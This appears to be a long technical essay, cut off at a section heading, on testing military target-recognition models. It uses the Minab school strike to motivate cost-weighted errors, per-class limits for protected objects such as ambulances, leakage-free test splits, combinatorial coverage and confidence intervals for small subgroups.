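On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Minab school. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, though counts vary. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. Most of what is known comes from unnamed officials.

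Their accounts point to an outdated record. In 2013 the school building and the base belonged to one compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The official database still listed the site as military. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noted changes there in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to that database. Others reviewed the building several more times without updating the record. SAN also relays a CNN report that targeting systems flagged some records as outdated, and that commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway.

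Officials name overreliance on AI tools among the causes, along with rushed planning and cuts to the staff who protect civilians. But no published account describes a vision model misreading a current image, which is a different failure from relying too much on software that passes along an old record. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge, thinks the missiles almost certainly flew to given coordinates. If so, no detector had to recognise anything. Palantir, whose Maven Smart System the planners used, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. IBTimes UK notes that the Vals AI experiments don't establish that any of the tested models contributed to the strike.

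Image recognition might have caught the mistake, but only if someone had run it on recent images with "school" among its classes, and its output had reached the people approving targets. The analyst's remark never reached them, so a correct detection could have been lost in the same way.

If US forces had correctly identified all of the other thousand or so targets they hit on the first day of the war, the target list would have been about 99.9% accurate.

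### Giving errors different costs

Accuracy counts every error equally. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that this matters more in medicine, where some errors can kill, than in ordinary image classification, where most errors are about equally serious. It matters for weapons for the same reason as in medicine.

Suppose a test has 100 targets, 10 ambulances, and 890 wrecks and decoys with nobody inside. The penalty is 5 for missing a target, 1 for reporting a wreck or decoy as a target (a wasted munition), and 100 for reporting an ambulance as a target.

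| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed targets | 10 | 25 |
| Wrecks and decoys reported | 12 | 20 |
| Ambulances reported | 6 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| Total cost | 662 | 245 |

Model A makes fewer errors than B, but its weighted total is more than twice as high. The weight of 100 is arbitrary, but the ranking doesn't depend on it much. If each ambulance error has weight $w$, the totals are $62 + 6w$ for A and $145 + w$ for B, so B is better whenever $w$ exceeds about 17. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that it is above 17.

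The penalties for different errors also affect when a system should report a target. Suppose an object is either a target, with probability $p$, or an ambulance. Withholding the report has an expected penalty of $5p$ and making it has one of $100(1-p)$, so the system should report only if $p$ is above about 95%. An ordinary classifier picks the likelier class and would report at 51%. But the 95% threshold protects ambulances only if the probabilities are calibrated, and in a new region they often aren't. A model as overconfident as the one in the Air Force missile test could assign probabilities above the threshold and still be wrong most of the time.

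A total harm score has the same weakness as average accuracy, because enough correct detections can offset a struck ambulance. Whether to allow that offset is partly a legal question.

### What the duty to distinguish implies for tests

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts this duty as binding customary law. The law permits some incidental harm to civilians if it isn't excessive, but an ambulance at work isn't a lawful target, however many tanks are destroyed. A separate error limit for each protected class therefore fits the law better than a single total in which good results on one class can offset errors on another.

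Evaluators can also use the law to choose which classes to count. Separating civilians from combatants isn't enough, because it is illegal to attack combatants who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Medics, ambulances, hospitals and schools have their own protections, though some can lose them, for instance if fighters use a school as a firing position. An image often doesn't show enough to determine whether a person or building is protected. Self and colleagues similarly warned that deciding who is a combatant takes knowledge of the situation. But a test can measure how a model responds to visible signs such as raised hands, a stretcher or a red cross.

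Whether a red cross is visible depends on the sensor. A cross one metre wide spans about three pixels in a satellite image with 30-centimetre resolution. A cross painted on a metal panel leaves almost no trace in a radar image, which shows shape and material instead of colour. A radar model may therefore be unable to tell an ambulance from a similar van, even with perfect training data. Testers should then report that the sensor can't make the distinction, and users would need another source before treating "truck" as "military truck".

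Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, separately scores how often language models choose civilian and dual-use targets while commanding forces in simulated conflicts. That benchmark tests decisions, not recognition, but a table of recognition results could use the same layout, with the number of examples shown to the model and the share it reported as targets for each protected class and sensor.

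Such a table would still leave out the conditions of use. *Testing the Limits* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that companies mostly evaluate their models in controlled, static settings, which reveal little about use under time pressure and within a hierarchy. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) discusses the strike in relation to the duty to verify targets. An attacker must do what is feasible to check that a target is military, and a low test error rate is no substitute for checking a particular building.

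### Human analysts make these errors too

People also mistake civilians for combatants, as Minab suggests. Former military officials blamed humans and the stale data they had maintained, not AI, according to Air Force Times. A flawed model might still save lives if the alternative is a tired analyst, and a standard that applies only to machines could keep the worse option in use.

The reply is a good reason to compare models with people, but the comparison requires more detailed figures for people than the public has. The 84% accuracy reported for human analysts alongside Maven's 60% is also an average, which analysts could reach with very few errors on ambulances or with a great many. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues observe that medical experts work hard to learn to spot rare and dangerous cases, whereas ordinary model training gives a rare case little weight. A person and a model with the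 same average could therefore fail on quite different objects. The model could also do better than people on rare cases, for example if analysts under pressure stopped looking closely while the model applied the same threshold to every image.

Testers should include the protected classes in any comparison of analysts and models. They should also test analysts who work with a model's suggestions, because armies mostly use these systems that way, and an analyst who accepts suggestions too readily will repeat the model's errors.

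When people identify targets, the breakdown should also cover the records they use. Someone could check a random sample of database entries against recent images and compare the error rate of entries reviewed in the past year with that of entries not updated for a decade. A mostly current database would score well overall, and the old entries, like the one for Minab, would make up little of the score.

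## Designing tests that separate regions, sensors and angles

A breakdown of scores by region, sensor or class is only as reliable as the test images. If the test images nearly repeat the training images, every score in the breakdown will be too high, including the worst one. If no test image shows a forest in winter, the breakdown will have no score for that condition. Test designers therefore have to decide which conditions to collect and how to divide the images between training and testing.

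### Leakage from a random split

The usual method is to set aside a random fifth of the images for testing. That works when the images are independent, but military imagery often comes in long sequences. In a one-minute video of 1,800 frames, almost every test frame has a neighbour on each side. Each neighbour has an 80% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that at least one is there is $1 - 0.2^2$, or 96%. The model has therefore trained on a labelled frame taken a thirtieth of a second before or after nearly every test frame.

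Researchers call this leakage. It also inflated the random-split scores on the radar benchmark ATRNet-STAR, where background-only controls exposed part of the problem.

When a model scores lower in a new region than on a random split of frames, part of the drop comes from leakage and the rest from the change of region. Testing the model on new flights over the original region can separate the two. Suppose it scores 97% on the random split, 85% on new flights over the same region, and 50% in a new region. Then 12 of the 47 lost points come from leakage and ordinary differences between flights, and 35 come from the change of region.

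### Holding out whole groups

Developers can prevent most leakage by labeling each image with a group, such as the flight it came from, and putting each whole group in either the training set or the test set. *REDNET-ML* (2026), which detects harmful algal blooms off Oman, keeps all image pieces from one satellite overpass together. *DeepSat* (2015), a land-cover project, took its 400,000 training patches and 100,000 test patches from separate image tiles. Separate tiles keep near-copies of training patches out of the test set, but the tiles may still show similar terrain, so this split doesn't measure performance in a new region.

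The right group depends on what the developer wants to claim.

| Claim | What to hold out of training |
|---|---|
| The model works on the next flight over a known area | Whole flights |
| It works next winter | All images from the latest winter |
| It works in a new country | All images of one country, from every sensor |
| It works with a new sensor | All images from one sensor |
| It works at a new angle | A wide band of angles |

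The band of angles withheld from training has to be wide, because a single missing angle still has close neighbours on both sides in the training data. Liu and colleagues, for instance, trained on only 60 degrees of azimuth and tested on the other 300.

A developer with images from four regions can train four models, leaving a different region out of each, and test each model on the region left out of its training. The developer will probably train the fielded model on all four regions, so none of the four scores describes it exactly. The scores estimate how well the same training method works in a new region, and the spread between them matters as much as their average.

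Holding out groups of images can't show which condition caused a failure when two conditions always occur together. If the thermal camera flew only over desert and the daylight camera only over forest, leaving desert images out of training also leaves out every thermal image, and a low score could come from either the terrain or the sensor. The 2021 Air Force missile test had the same weakness. Models can also learn to rely on such overlaps. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation for a tool that checks datasets, warns of detectors that use the sensor platform as a proxy for the target's class. Only new images, such as thermal images of forest, can separate the two conditions.

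### A table of conditions

Planning the collection as a table shows which images are missing. Four regions, three sensors, four seasons and five classes make 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 240 combinations, which is too many flights for most programmes. But there are only 95 pairs of values, such as "forest and radar" or "winter and tank":

$$4{\cdot}3 + 4{\cdot}4 + 4{\cdot}5 + 3{\cdot}4 + 3{\cdot}5 + 4{\cdot}5 = 95$$

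Each combination covers six pairs at once, so a small number of combinations can cover them all. At least 20 are necessary, because there are 20 pairs of region and class and each combination contains only one of them. This plan covers all 95 pairs with exactly 20 combinations:

| Class | Desert | Forest | Steppe | Coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | winter, daylight | spring, thermal | summer, radar | autumn, daylight |
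| Launcher | spring, radar | summer, daylight | autumn, thermal | winter, radar |
| Truck | summer, thermal | autumn, radar | winter, daylight | spring, thermal |
| Ambulance | autumn, daylight | winter, thermal | spring, radar | summer, daylight |
| Car | winter, radar | spring, daylight | summer, thermal | autumn, radar |

The idea comes from software testing, where engineers found that interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures. Engineers who choose tests by judgement often leave some pairs untested. Manual tests at the train maker Bombardier Transportation covered an average of 78.6% of pairs and 57% of triples, according to an analysis cited in a draft white paper from the US standards institute, NIST (2021).

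Some failures need more than two conditions. Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy* gives examples from self-driving cars. One camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, which takes two conditions, but other sensors failed because of rain, the car's angle and the direction of the sun. The 20 combinations above contain only 80 of the 248 possible triples. They include thermal images of a forest in winter, but only of ambulances. An army that expects to fly thermal cameras over forests in winter should test all five classes in those conditions.

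The plan can reveal a failure without identifying its cause. If the model misses launchers on the steppe in autumn with the thermal camera, any one of those conditions could be responsible, or several together. Twelve other combinations differ from this one in only one condition, and testing some of them would narrow down the cause.

Each combination also needs many test images. Ordinary software usually fails every time it receives the same bad input, so one test can expose the fault, but a trained model may recognise one tank in the snow and miss the next. A single training example of a combination may also not be enough to influence a model, as Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*. In their pilot study, adding more data didn't always fix the effects of an uneven mix.

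The mix of conditions therefore needs checking as well as the list of combinations. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a procedure based on European aviation rules that checks the mix before the combinations. The mix comes first because adding data to correct it also changes which combinations are present.

When a programme can't collect data for every condition, it can use test results to choose what to collect next. *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025) varied the season, time of day and location of the training images and fitted a statistical model to the test scores. Collecting images under conditions chosen with this model gave better results than collecting at random, including for detecting aeroplanes in aerial images.

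### Measuring what the training data lack

Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations that a dataset contains. If $U_t$ is the set of all valid combinations of $t$ values and $D_t$ is the set found in the data, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|D_t|}{|U_t|}$$

The 20-cell plan has a coverage of 100% for pairs and 32% for triples.

To judge a planned deployment, it is more useful to compare two datasets directly. The coverage difference is the share of combinations in the deployment data $T$ that never occur in the training data $S$:

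$$\text{difference} = \frac{|T_t \setminus S_t|}{|T_t|}$$

Suppose an army trained a model on daylight images of desert and coast, covering every season and class, and now wants to fly thermal cameras over a forest in winter. The deployment contains 18 pairs. The training data include five of them, winter with each of the five classes, so 13 are new and the difference is 72%.

### Aircraft in two parts of California

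Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) applied these measures to satellite images from Southern and Northern California. The task was to decide whether an image showed an aeroplane. According to *Structured Relevance Determination and Channel Additive Gaussian Processes for Image Data* (2026), the collection has 32,000 images of only 20 by 20 pixels, 8,000 of which show an aeroplane in the centre.

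*Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) describes each image by 12 features: the average and variance of its red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. Each feature is divided into three ranges, giving 36 values, and pairing these with the two classes gives 72 pairs. The paper lists which of these pairs were present.

| | South | North |
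|---|---|---|
| Images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs present, out of 72 | 60 | 67 |
| Pairs absent from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

Eight combinations of object and image condition appear in the northern images but not the southern ones. All eight involve aeroplanes, for example in dark images or images with widely varying brightness. A model trained on southern images got 93% of the northern images right, short of the 98% the team wanted. According to Kuhn, a model trained on northern images showed no drop in the south, although it had only half as many training images. The differences in coverage fit these results, because the northern set was more varied despite being smaller.

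SoS-VO's *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary by some of the same researchers, says that the coverage difference could have predicted the result. But they made that judgement after the result was known, about one pair of regions, and a random guess would have picked the right direction half the time. The 12% also doesn't determine the size of the drop, since another classifier, in *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021), fell from 98% to 85% on the same move north.

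The coverage difference was a sign that the regions differed, but the missing combinations probably didn't cause most of the errors, because few images contained them. For a retraining experiment, the team selected 146 northern images with new combinations of five values, including the class. Those images make up 1.3% of the northern set. If no other northern images had new combinations, these would explain little more than a quarter of the five-point shortfall, even if the southern model got every one wrong.

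Retraining with such images helped. When the team added 157 northern images chosen for their new combinations, with or without the class, accuracy in the north rose from 93% to 97%. Adding 157 random northern images raised it to 95%. But the team removed the added images from the test, and removing 157 unusual images could by itself raise the score by up to 1.4 points. Much of the two-point advantage over random images may therefore come from an easier test.

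### The choice of factors

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a related experiment in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, training a network on upright handwritten digits and testing it on rotated ones. At 45 degrees, it got 49% right when all of an image's pairs of values had occurred in training, and 18% when at least one pair was new. This result is good evidence that coverage can pick out harder test images, and it counters the claim by some critics that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural images.

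It is weaker evidence that coverage can forecast a drop. The share of new pairs was 7% at rotations of both 15 and 75 degrees, while accuracy fell from 95% to 20%. The share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily, but that share had been almost zero for the failing move in California. The relation also disappeared when the researchers left out the only factor that changed much with rotation.

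Coverage therefore depends on recording the factors that matter. A dataset could cover every pair of region, sensor, season and class without containing one vehicle under a net. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a presentation with the same title as the digits paper, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) looked for the important factors by leaving one value of a factor out of training at a time. They used RarePlanes, a set of satellite images of aircraft. The evidence of an effect on F1 was strong for biome and hour of day, weaker for resolution, and inconclusive for season and viewing angle. Viewing angle mattered a lot for buildings in Atlanta, so the factors that matter for one task may not be the ones that matter for another.

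### Distances between places

Distance measures compare two places without sorting images into categories. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one collection with another. One pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the image's coordinates. The cost of matching image $i$ from the training country with image $j$ from the new country is

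$$c_{ij} = \lambda\, d_{\text{image}}(i,j) + (1-\lambda)\, d_{\text{location}}(i,j)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the images against the locations. The distance between the countries is

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of the whole matched between $i$ and $j$, and every image in a country has an equal share in total.

Suppose two countries have two images each. If we match first with first and second with second, the pairs differ by 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3. If we match each country's first image with the other's second, the differences are 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. The distance between the countries is the smaller average, 0.3.

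Zhang and colleagues compared these distances with the share of accuracy lost when a model trained in another country replaces one trained locally. If the local model is right 60% of the time and the imported one 45%, the loss is 25%. The table gives results for 25 countries in Functional Map of the World, the satellite image collection that *WILDS* used for its continental comparison.

| Distance based on | Rank correlation with loss | Variation explained ($R^2$) |
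|---|---|---|
| Distance on the globe | 0.24 | 9% |
| Images | 0.46 | 14% |
| Location features | 0.65 | 41% |
| Images and location features | 0.62 | 29% |

The location features come from GeoCLIP, a network trained to match coordinates with photographs taken there. They need no images of the new country, which is an advantage before a deployment. A rank correlation of 0.65 is high enough to help choose between several models or training countries, but not to guarantee a level of accuracy, since 59% of the variation in losses remains unexplained. On photographs of everyday objects from 19 countries, no version explained more than 19% of the variation.

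The distance also leaves out several causes of failure. It ignores labels, so it can't account for a roof type that indicates wealth in one country and poverty in another. The location features don't change with the season or the sensor. The distance between two places is also the same in both directions, whereas accuracy in California dropped in only one. Zhang and colleagues tested only classification, in countries with plenty of data, so the results may not carry over to finding vehicles in a closed country.

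Averages over whole regions can also hide a small group of unfamiliar images. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* used a different statistical distance and found an average of 5.60 between two samples from Southern California and 5.97 between southern and northern samples. Few people would expect a 13-point drop in accuracy from such a small difference. The northern aeroplanes that the model missed were about twice as far from the southern ones as those it found, but a user without labels doesn't know which aeroplanes the model has missed.

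### Simulated blur and haze

Testers can also degrade existing images. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has funded open-source software for this, including Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit. The toolkit adds effects such as blur, noise and haze, and can simulate a particular camera from details such as its lens and altitude. A tester increases an effect in steps and notes where accuracy falls below the required level.

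A standard formula for haze is

$$I = Jt + A(1-t)$$

where $J$ is the clear pixel's brightness, $A$ is the brightness of the haze and $t$ is the share of light that gets through. Suppose a tank has a brightness of 20, the ground 120 and the haze 200. If half the light gets through, the tank rises to 110 and the ground to 160, so the contrast between them falls from 100 to 50.

This kind of test changes one condition at a time and keeps the original labels. But results on altered images may be a poor guide to performance in new places. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 models and found that robustness to artificial changes often didn't carry over to naturally different images. Simulation is a better guide when it matches the real change. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues,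 2021) found that methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with real blurry photographs. In the satellite images of Atlanta, by contrast, lowering the resolution reproduced little of the drop in performance at slanted angles.

Image generators can make more complicated changes, such as turning day into night. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) uses one to fill gaps in test sets and reports that the added images led to a better choice of model for wildlife photographs and driving scenes. Those results cover only day and night. If a model fails on simulated haze, developers have good reason to investigate, but a pass doesn't show that it will work in real haze over unfamiliar terrain.

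### Trials with soldiers

Field trials include problems that image datasets leave out, such as vibration, dirty lenses and overworked operators. ExecutiveGov reports that the US Army's C5ISR Center tested its aided target recognition with an operational unit and used the soldiers' feedback to adapt it for drone missions. The Army plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

Feedback from soldiers rarely reveals misses. To count them, testers have to place vehicles at recorded positions and compare those positions with the system's reports. Trials can also suffer from leakage. If developers adjust the software to one unit's missions and then score it on the same missions, the score will be too high. Testing with a second unit at another site would give a fairer score.

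A trial at one site covers few conditions. Even if the Army flew all three sensors over all five classes at Yuma, a single-season trial would cover only 32 of the 95 pairs in the earlier example, and the region would again be desert. The trial should also include analysts working without the software, since the National Academies expect users to judge an AI system against how well the work went before the system was introduced.

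### Places and equipment that nobody can sample

An army can't fly test missions over an enemy's country or bring that enemy's newest launcher to Yuma for testing, but it can collect some of the data it needs. Satellites can photograph the terrain in every season, and exported or captured vehicles can stand in for some of the enemy's. Planners usually know the likely landscape and viewing angle before they have any images from the mission, and Cody and colleagues propose using such details to choose among existing models. Lanus and colleagues describe a user who has a desert-trained model and an upcoming arctic mission. That user could switch to a model with better coverage, collect or generate the missing images, or require human oversight wherever the training data have gaps.

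However, the data that is easiest to collect can be misleading. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* describes a hydraulic machine that engineers took apart and rebuilt. On a scale from 0 to 1, sensor readings from the healthy machine shifted by 0.22 after the rebuild, while readings from the damaged machine shifted by 0.54. Operators usually have only healthy readings, so they would underestimate the change. Similarly, an enemy's roads and civilian traffic may closely resemble the training images while its hidden launchers don't.

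Testing on regions left out of training gives some idea of how much accuracy a model will lose in a new region. If models trained by the same method lose 10, 15, 20 and 40 points in four such regions, planners should expect a loss in a fifth and prepare for a large one. They can't treat 40 points as the limit, because the four regions weren't chosen at random and none of them contained an enemy trying to hide. Developers can test for unfamiliar equipment in the same way, by leaving one version of a tank out of training and testing on it.

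Once a war starts, the first labelled images from the new region are valuable for testing as well as retraining. Developers should set aside all the images from certain roads and days to test each update, even though they will want to train on everything, as Maven's vendors presumably did in 2022.

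## Measuring small subgroups with few test images

Testers will at first have few labelled images from a new region, and few of ambulances, new missile launchers or tanks in snow. The subgroups that matter most therefore tend to have the least certain scores. Testers who report these scores have to show how much of each could be due to chance.

### Intervals for a single score

Suppose a model is right on 27 of 30 snow images, a score of 90%. On another 30 images, it might have been right on 25 or 29. A 95% confidence interval is a range that accounts for this variation. If testers repeated the test many times with new images and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true accuracy.

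The textbook interval for a score $\hat p$ on $n$ images is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For 27 out of 30, it runs from 79% to an impossible 101%. For 30 out of 30 it shrinks to a single point, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It keeps every possible true accuracy that lies within $z$ standard errors of the score, and calculates the standard error from that possible accuracy, not from the score. With $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval, the two ends are

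$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 27 correct out of 30, this gives a range of about 74% to 97%. The range extends further below 90% than above it because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared methods for calculating confidence intervals on 80,000 simulated test sets of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, also gave intervals that were too narrow. The Wilson interval was reliable at every size. The study was about language models, but the arithmetic is the same for any right-or-wrong score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust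 the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for small tests.

F1 isn't a simple share of right answers, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply to it. Bowyer and colleagues instead start from the counts of correct reports, false reports and misses. They draw thousands of sets of underlying rates that are plausible given those counts, compute F1 for each set, and use the middle 95% of the F1 values as the interval.

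When a test finds no errors, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true error rate. If that rate is $e$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-e)^n$, which falls to 5% when $e$ is about $3/n$. A model that makes no errors in 100 trials could therefore still have an error rate of about 3%. To support a claim that a model mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 ambulances for military vehicles, testers would need to try it on about 300 ambulances and find no mistakes. By the same rule, the OpenAI models that never marked the Minab school in 32 attempts could still mark it in about 9% of further attempts.

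### Images that are not independent

These formulas assume that each image is an independent trial. But images of the same truck on the same flight share the same paint, parking spot, light and haze, so if the model gets one wrong, it will probably get the others wrong too.

Suppose a test has 300 images, 30 from each of ten flights, and the model gets 30, 30, 30, 30, 29, 29, 28, 27, 22 and 15 right. Its accuracy is 270 out of 300, or 90%. The Wilson interval, which treats the images as 300 independent trials, is 86% to 93%. But two flights produced 23 of the 30 errors, and a different set of ten flights might have included no flights like those two, or four of them.

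With $m$ images per flight, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results on two images from the same flight. If $\rho$ is 0, every image counts fully. If it is 1, each flight counts as a single observation, a point that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also makes about groups of related questions. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.26, so the 300 images are worth about 35. Three images from each of 100 flights would be worth nearly 200 at the same correlation, which is why extra flights help much more than extra frames.

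Testers can also get an interval by resampling whole flights. A program draws ten flights at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and computes the accuracy on all the images from the drawn flights. It repeats the draw and the calculation thousands of times and keeps the middle 95% of the results. In the example, this gives an interval of about 79% to 98%. If several flights cover the same site, the program should draw sites instead.

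Resampling works poorly with a handful of flights because there are too few to show how much flights vary. If the model made no errors on any of them, the interval would again shrink to a point. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that the usual correction for grouping also gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy gave accurate intervals. The simulated data followed that same model, which gave it an advantage, but its intervals are still a better choice than ones that ignore the grouping.

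How the images should be grouped depends on the claim being made. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a detector gives the same answer every time, its accuracy on the fixed set is known exactly, and only its accuracy on the wider population needs an uncertainty interval. It is unclear what wider population the MSTAR radar benchmark represents. According to *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016), the standard test images show vehicles with the same serial numbers as those in training. Hundreds of images of one tank may be good evidence of how well the model recognises that tank from many directions, but they are close to a single observation of how well it recognises other tanks of the same type.

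### The lowest of many scores

When subgroups are small, worst-group accuracy also reflects bad luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 subgroups, and each subgroup has 30 independent test images. The lowest of the 20 scores will average about 79%. In nearly four out of five such tests, at least one subgroup will score 80% or less, and in more than half, at least one will score 100%. A reader would then see a gap of about 20 points between subgroups on which the model is equally accurate.

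The same thing happens with other summaries of how much subgroups differ. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six of them, including the gap between the best and worst group, and found that all six exaggerated the true differences. In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. An ordinary bootstrap interval for the variance, calculated from the group scores, missed zero in all 1,000 repetitions.

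Their basic correction subtracts the variance that chance alone would produce:

$$\text{true variance} \approx \text{variance of the scores} - \text{average of } \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n_k}$$

With 30 images per subgroup and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 5.5 points in measured accuracy. If the observed standard deviation across subgroups is 9 points, the real differences between them have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{9^2 - 5.5^2}$, or 7 points. Intervals for this estimate need a second correction because resampling adds its own noise.

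Ignoring a low score is still risky, because a subgroup that scores 80% on 30 images could have a true accuracy of 65%. Sampling error also shrinks as subgroups grow. On Functional Map of the World, accuracy in Africa is 32% on roughly 2,500 images, which is far too low to be explained by chance.

### Planned lists, corrected intervals and fresh images

The simplest protection is to write down the subgroups before anyone sees the results. In *meval*, a set of statistical tools for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against inspecting the scores before choosing which subgroups to test. Someone who looks through 200 combinations and reports the worst three has in effect run 200 tests.

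Testers can then widen the intervals to allow for the number of subgroups. With 20 subgroups, 99.75% intervals keep the chance that at least one misses its true value to about 5%. A score of 23 out of 30 has an ordinary 95% interval of 59% to 88%, which seems to rule out a true accuracy of 90%, but the widened interval of 49% to 92% includes it. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni method, which is slightly less strict. It ranks the subgroups by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference. For 20 subgroups, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit.

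A programme doesn't need to widen the intervals if it will field a model only when the lower end of every subgroup's interval is above the required accuracy. A subgroup below the requirement has only about a 2.5% chance of passing, and adding subgroups can only make approval harder. If the programme approves each region separately, wider intervals are worth using, because every extra region is another chance for one below the requirement to pass.

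Testing the lowest-scoring subgroup on new images settles most remaining doubts about whether the model fails there. If the lowest of 20 scores was bad luck, the model should get about 27 of 30 new images right. If the model really fails on that subgroup, the new score will be low too. The new score needs no correction for multiple comparisons because only one subgroup is being tested.

Expected calibration error rises as a subgroup shrinks, even if nothing else changes. A perfectly calibrated model that always reports 90% confidence has, on average, a measured calibration error of about 7 points on ten images and less than 1 point on a thousand. Average precision and F1 depend on the share of targets, so Sutariya and Petersen advise against comparing them between subgroups where that share differs.

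Their tools also let a user leave out subgroups below a minimum size. This keeps a table readable, but Lum and colleagues object that it can exclude the groups that already get the least attention. In a military test, it could remove every protected class. A better table would keep the small subgroups, give the number of test images for each and mark their results as too uncertain to judge.

### Borrowing strength from other subgroups

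A hierarchical model treats the subgroups as related and moves each small subgroup's score towards the rest. In a simple version, the estimate for subgroup $k$ is

$$\hat\mu_k = \bar\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_k^2}\,(y_k - \bar\mu)$$

where $y_k$ is its own score, $\bar\mu$ is the average over subgroups, $\tau$ is how much true accuracy varies between subgroups and $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of the score. Suppose the average is 90%, $\tau$ is 5 points and $\sigma_k^2$ is $0.09/n_k$. A subgroup with 6 right answers out of 10 gets an estimate of 83%. One with 600 out of 1,000 gets 61%, because so many images outweigh the average.

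In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on hospital records. They drew samples of 5,000 admissions and divided them by race, age and sex into 32 subgroups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 people. They could check each estimate against a much better one from the full data, which had about 74,000 admissions. Borrowing made the estimates considerably more accurate, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer.

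Their own method borrows data mainly from subgroups that share an attribute. Applied to imagery, it would estimate accuracy on thermal images of forest from other thermal images and other forest images, and depart from that estimate if the subgroup's own results gave strong enough evidence. The same kind of model can test whether forest and thermal imaging together cause more errors than their separate effects would suggest. The method's intervals were up to 20% narrower than ordinary ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

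These gains are averages over many subgroups, and a subgroup that really is different can end up with a worse estimate than its raw score. If the model truly recognises only 60% of ambulances, the estimate of 83% from ten images is 23 points too high. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found this trade-off in educational testing, where heavy borrowing increased the error for very small groups that were unlike those they borrowed from. *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality* found that hierarchical models flagged fewer hospitals as unusually good or bad, which helps when most apparent outliers are noise but is dangerous when the purpose is to find the real one.

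More cautious versions allow some subgroups to differ from the rest. In a medical example with ten subgroups, *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) calculated that full borrowing gave each estimate as much information as 54 to 78 observations. The cautious versions could add considerably less, but each estimate still used much more information than the subgroup's own data provided.

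Hierarchical estimates are therefore useful for deciding where to collect more images, but not for concluding that a system is reliable on a protected class, because we have little reason to assume that accuracy on ambulances resembles accuracy on trucks. Testers should at least print the raw count beside the pooled estimate, and should not treat a failure to detect differences as proof that there are none. Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation in the rate of missed cases, and concluded that their samples were too small to tell.

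### Searching for failing subgroups by program

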